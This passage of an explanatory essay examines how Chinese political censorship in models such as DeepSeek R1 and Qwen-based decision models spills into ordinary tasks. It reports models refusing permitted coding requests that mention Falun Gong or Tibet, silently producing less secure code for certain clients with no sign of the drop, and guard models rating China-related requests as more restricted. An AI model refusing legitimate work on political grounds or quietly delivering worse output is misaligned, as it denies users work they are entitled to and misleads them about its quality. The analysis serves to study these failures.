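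When Ozerov gave models tasks that touched on politics only in passing, some inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's newest image model did this too. Chinese regulations do not explain the OpenAI result, but training data might. Fortune describes research in *Nature* on how government-controlled media can influence models built elsewhere, and notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. An unwanted phrase about Taiwan could embarrass a user, but it doesn't mean the model has become worse at writing or drawing.

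Political caution does more direct damage when a model's job is to judge requests. Companies use small "decision models" to decide which requests an AI system should answer or block, and many of these are built on Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports results from 496 pairs of requests, matched so that one was about China and the other about another place. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model rated the requests about China 16 points higher. The difference was almost zero for an OpenAI decision model.

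Hirundo, which also ran this study, patched 17 such models and cut the bias by 46 to 82%. On a public benchmark of 110,520 requests, no patched model lost more than a point of accuracy, and most changed by less than 0.2 points. A large bias on one subject had therefore barely affected the overall score, as we would expect if benchmarks miss the loss.

R1's translations and summaries are evidence against the idea that forbidden names disrupt everything the model does. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship in them, whether the source was a deleted Chinese article or one of 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, even though these texts were full of forbidden names.

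This result conflicts with CrowdStrike's less than it seems to. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and official replies, and did not report whether R1's translations of these articles were as accurate as its translations of other texts. CrowdStrike's insecure programs would also have passed a test that looked only for refusals. The researchers had used GPT-4o to translate the articles into English before giving them to R1, which might have behaved differently with the original Chinese. The test does show that R1 can work with politically sensitive text without reciting the official position, so a forbidden name alone is not enough to trigger its censorship.

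### Lost ability or changed willingness

A low score can mean that a model failed at a task or that it declined to try. Let $r$ be the share of requests that it refuses, and $s$ the share of its actual attempts that succeed. Its score is then

$$S = (1-r)\,s.$$

R1 can produce less secure code on political subjects because it refuses requests or because it writes worse programs. With the plain prompt, 81% of its programs were free of serious flaws. It refused 45% of the requests involving Falun Gong. If the programs it did write were as secure as usual, only $0.55 \times 0.81$, or about 45%, of those requests would produce secure code, and refusals would account for the whole 36-point drop. For the control system in Tibet, the secure share of the code fell from 81% to 72.8%, a loss of about 8 points in the quality of the code itself.

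The refusals reflect a change in willingness rather than ability. R1 often wrote a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of the code, in its reasoning trace before it refused a Falun Gong request. Booz Allen also paired requests about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, such as requests to detect each country's state hackers. It says the Chinese models refused every request about China and completed every one about Russia, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek V4-Pro's average refusal rate of only 8%. Still, a model that can write a detector for Russian hackers clearly has most of the skill needed to write one for Chinese hackers.

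The official statements that CEIAS found in answers about other countries also reflect changed willingness, as do the refusals that DeepSeek blamed for R1's lower score on Chinese SimpleQA. The bias in the decision models is closer to changed willingness too if it adds about 16 points to every request about China, because a developer could subtract those points and the model would still separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If the bias varies unpredictably between requests, the model has also lost some of its judgement.

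Insecure code is the best candidate for lost ability, but only in a limited sense. R1 writes a secure payment program when no one mentions Tibet, so the skill is still in its weights, but it no longer uses that skill reliably in a particular context. Asking for better work may not restore that reliability. With Hirundo's instruction to write secure code, apps for the US contractor were exploitable 74% of the time, compared with 70% without it. If political training caused the insecure code, it counts towards $C$.

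A loss confined to prompts that name such a client would barely change R1's average score. But companies often describe themselves in the system prompt of a coding tool, which is included in every request. A developer in Tibet who did that could face the full 8-point loss across all their requests, with no sign in R1's replies that the code was worse than usual.
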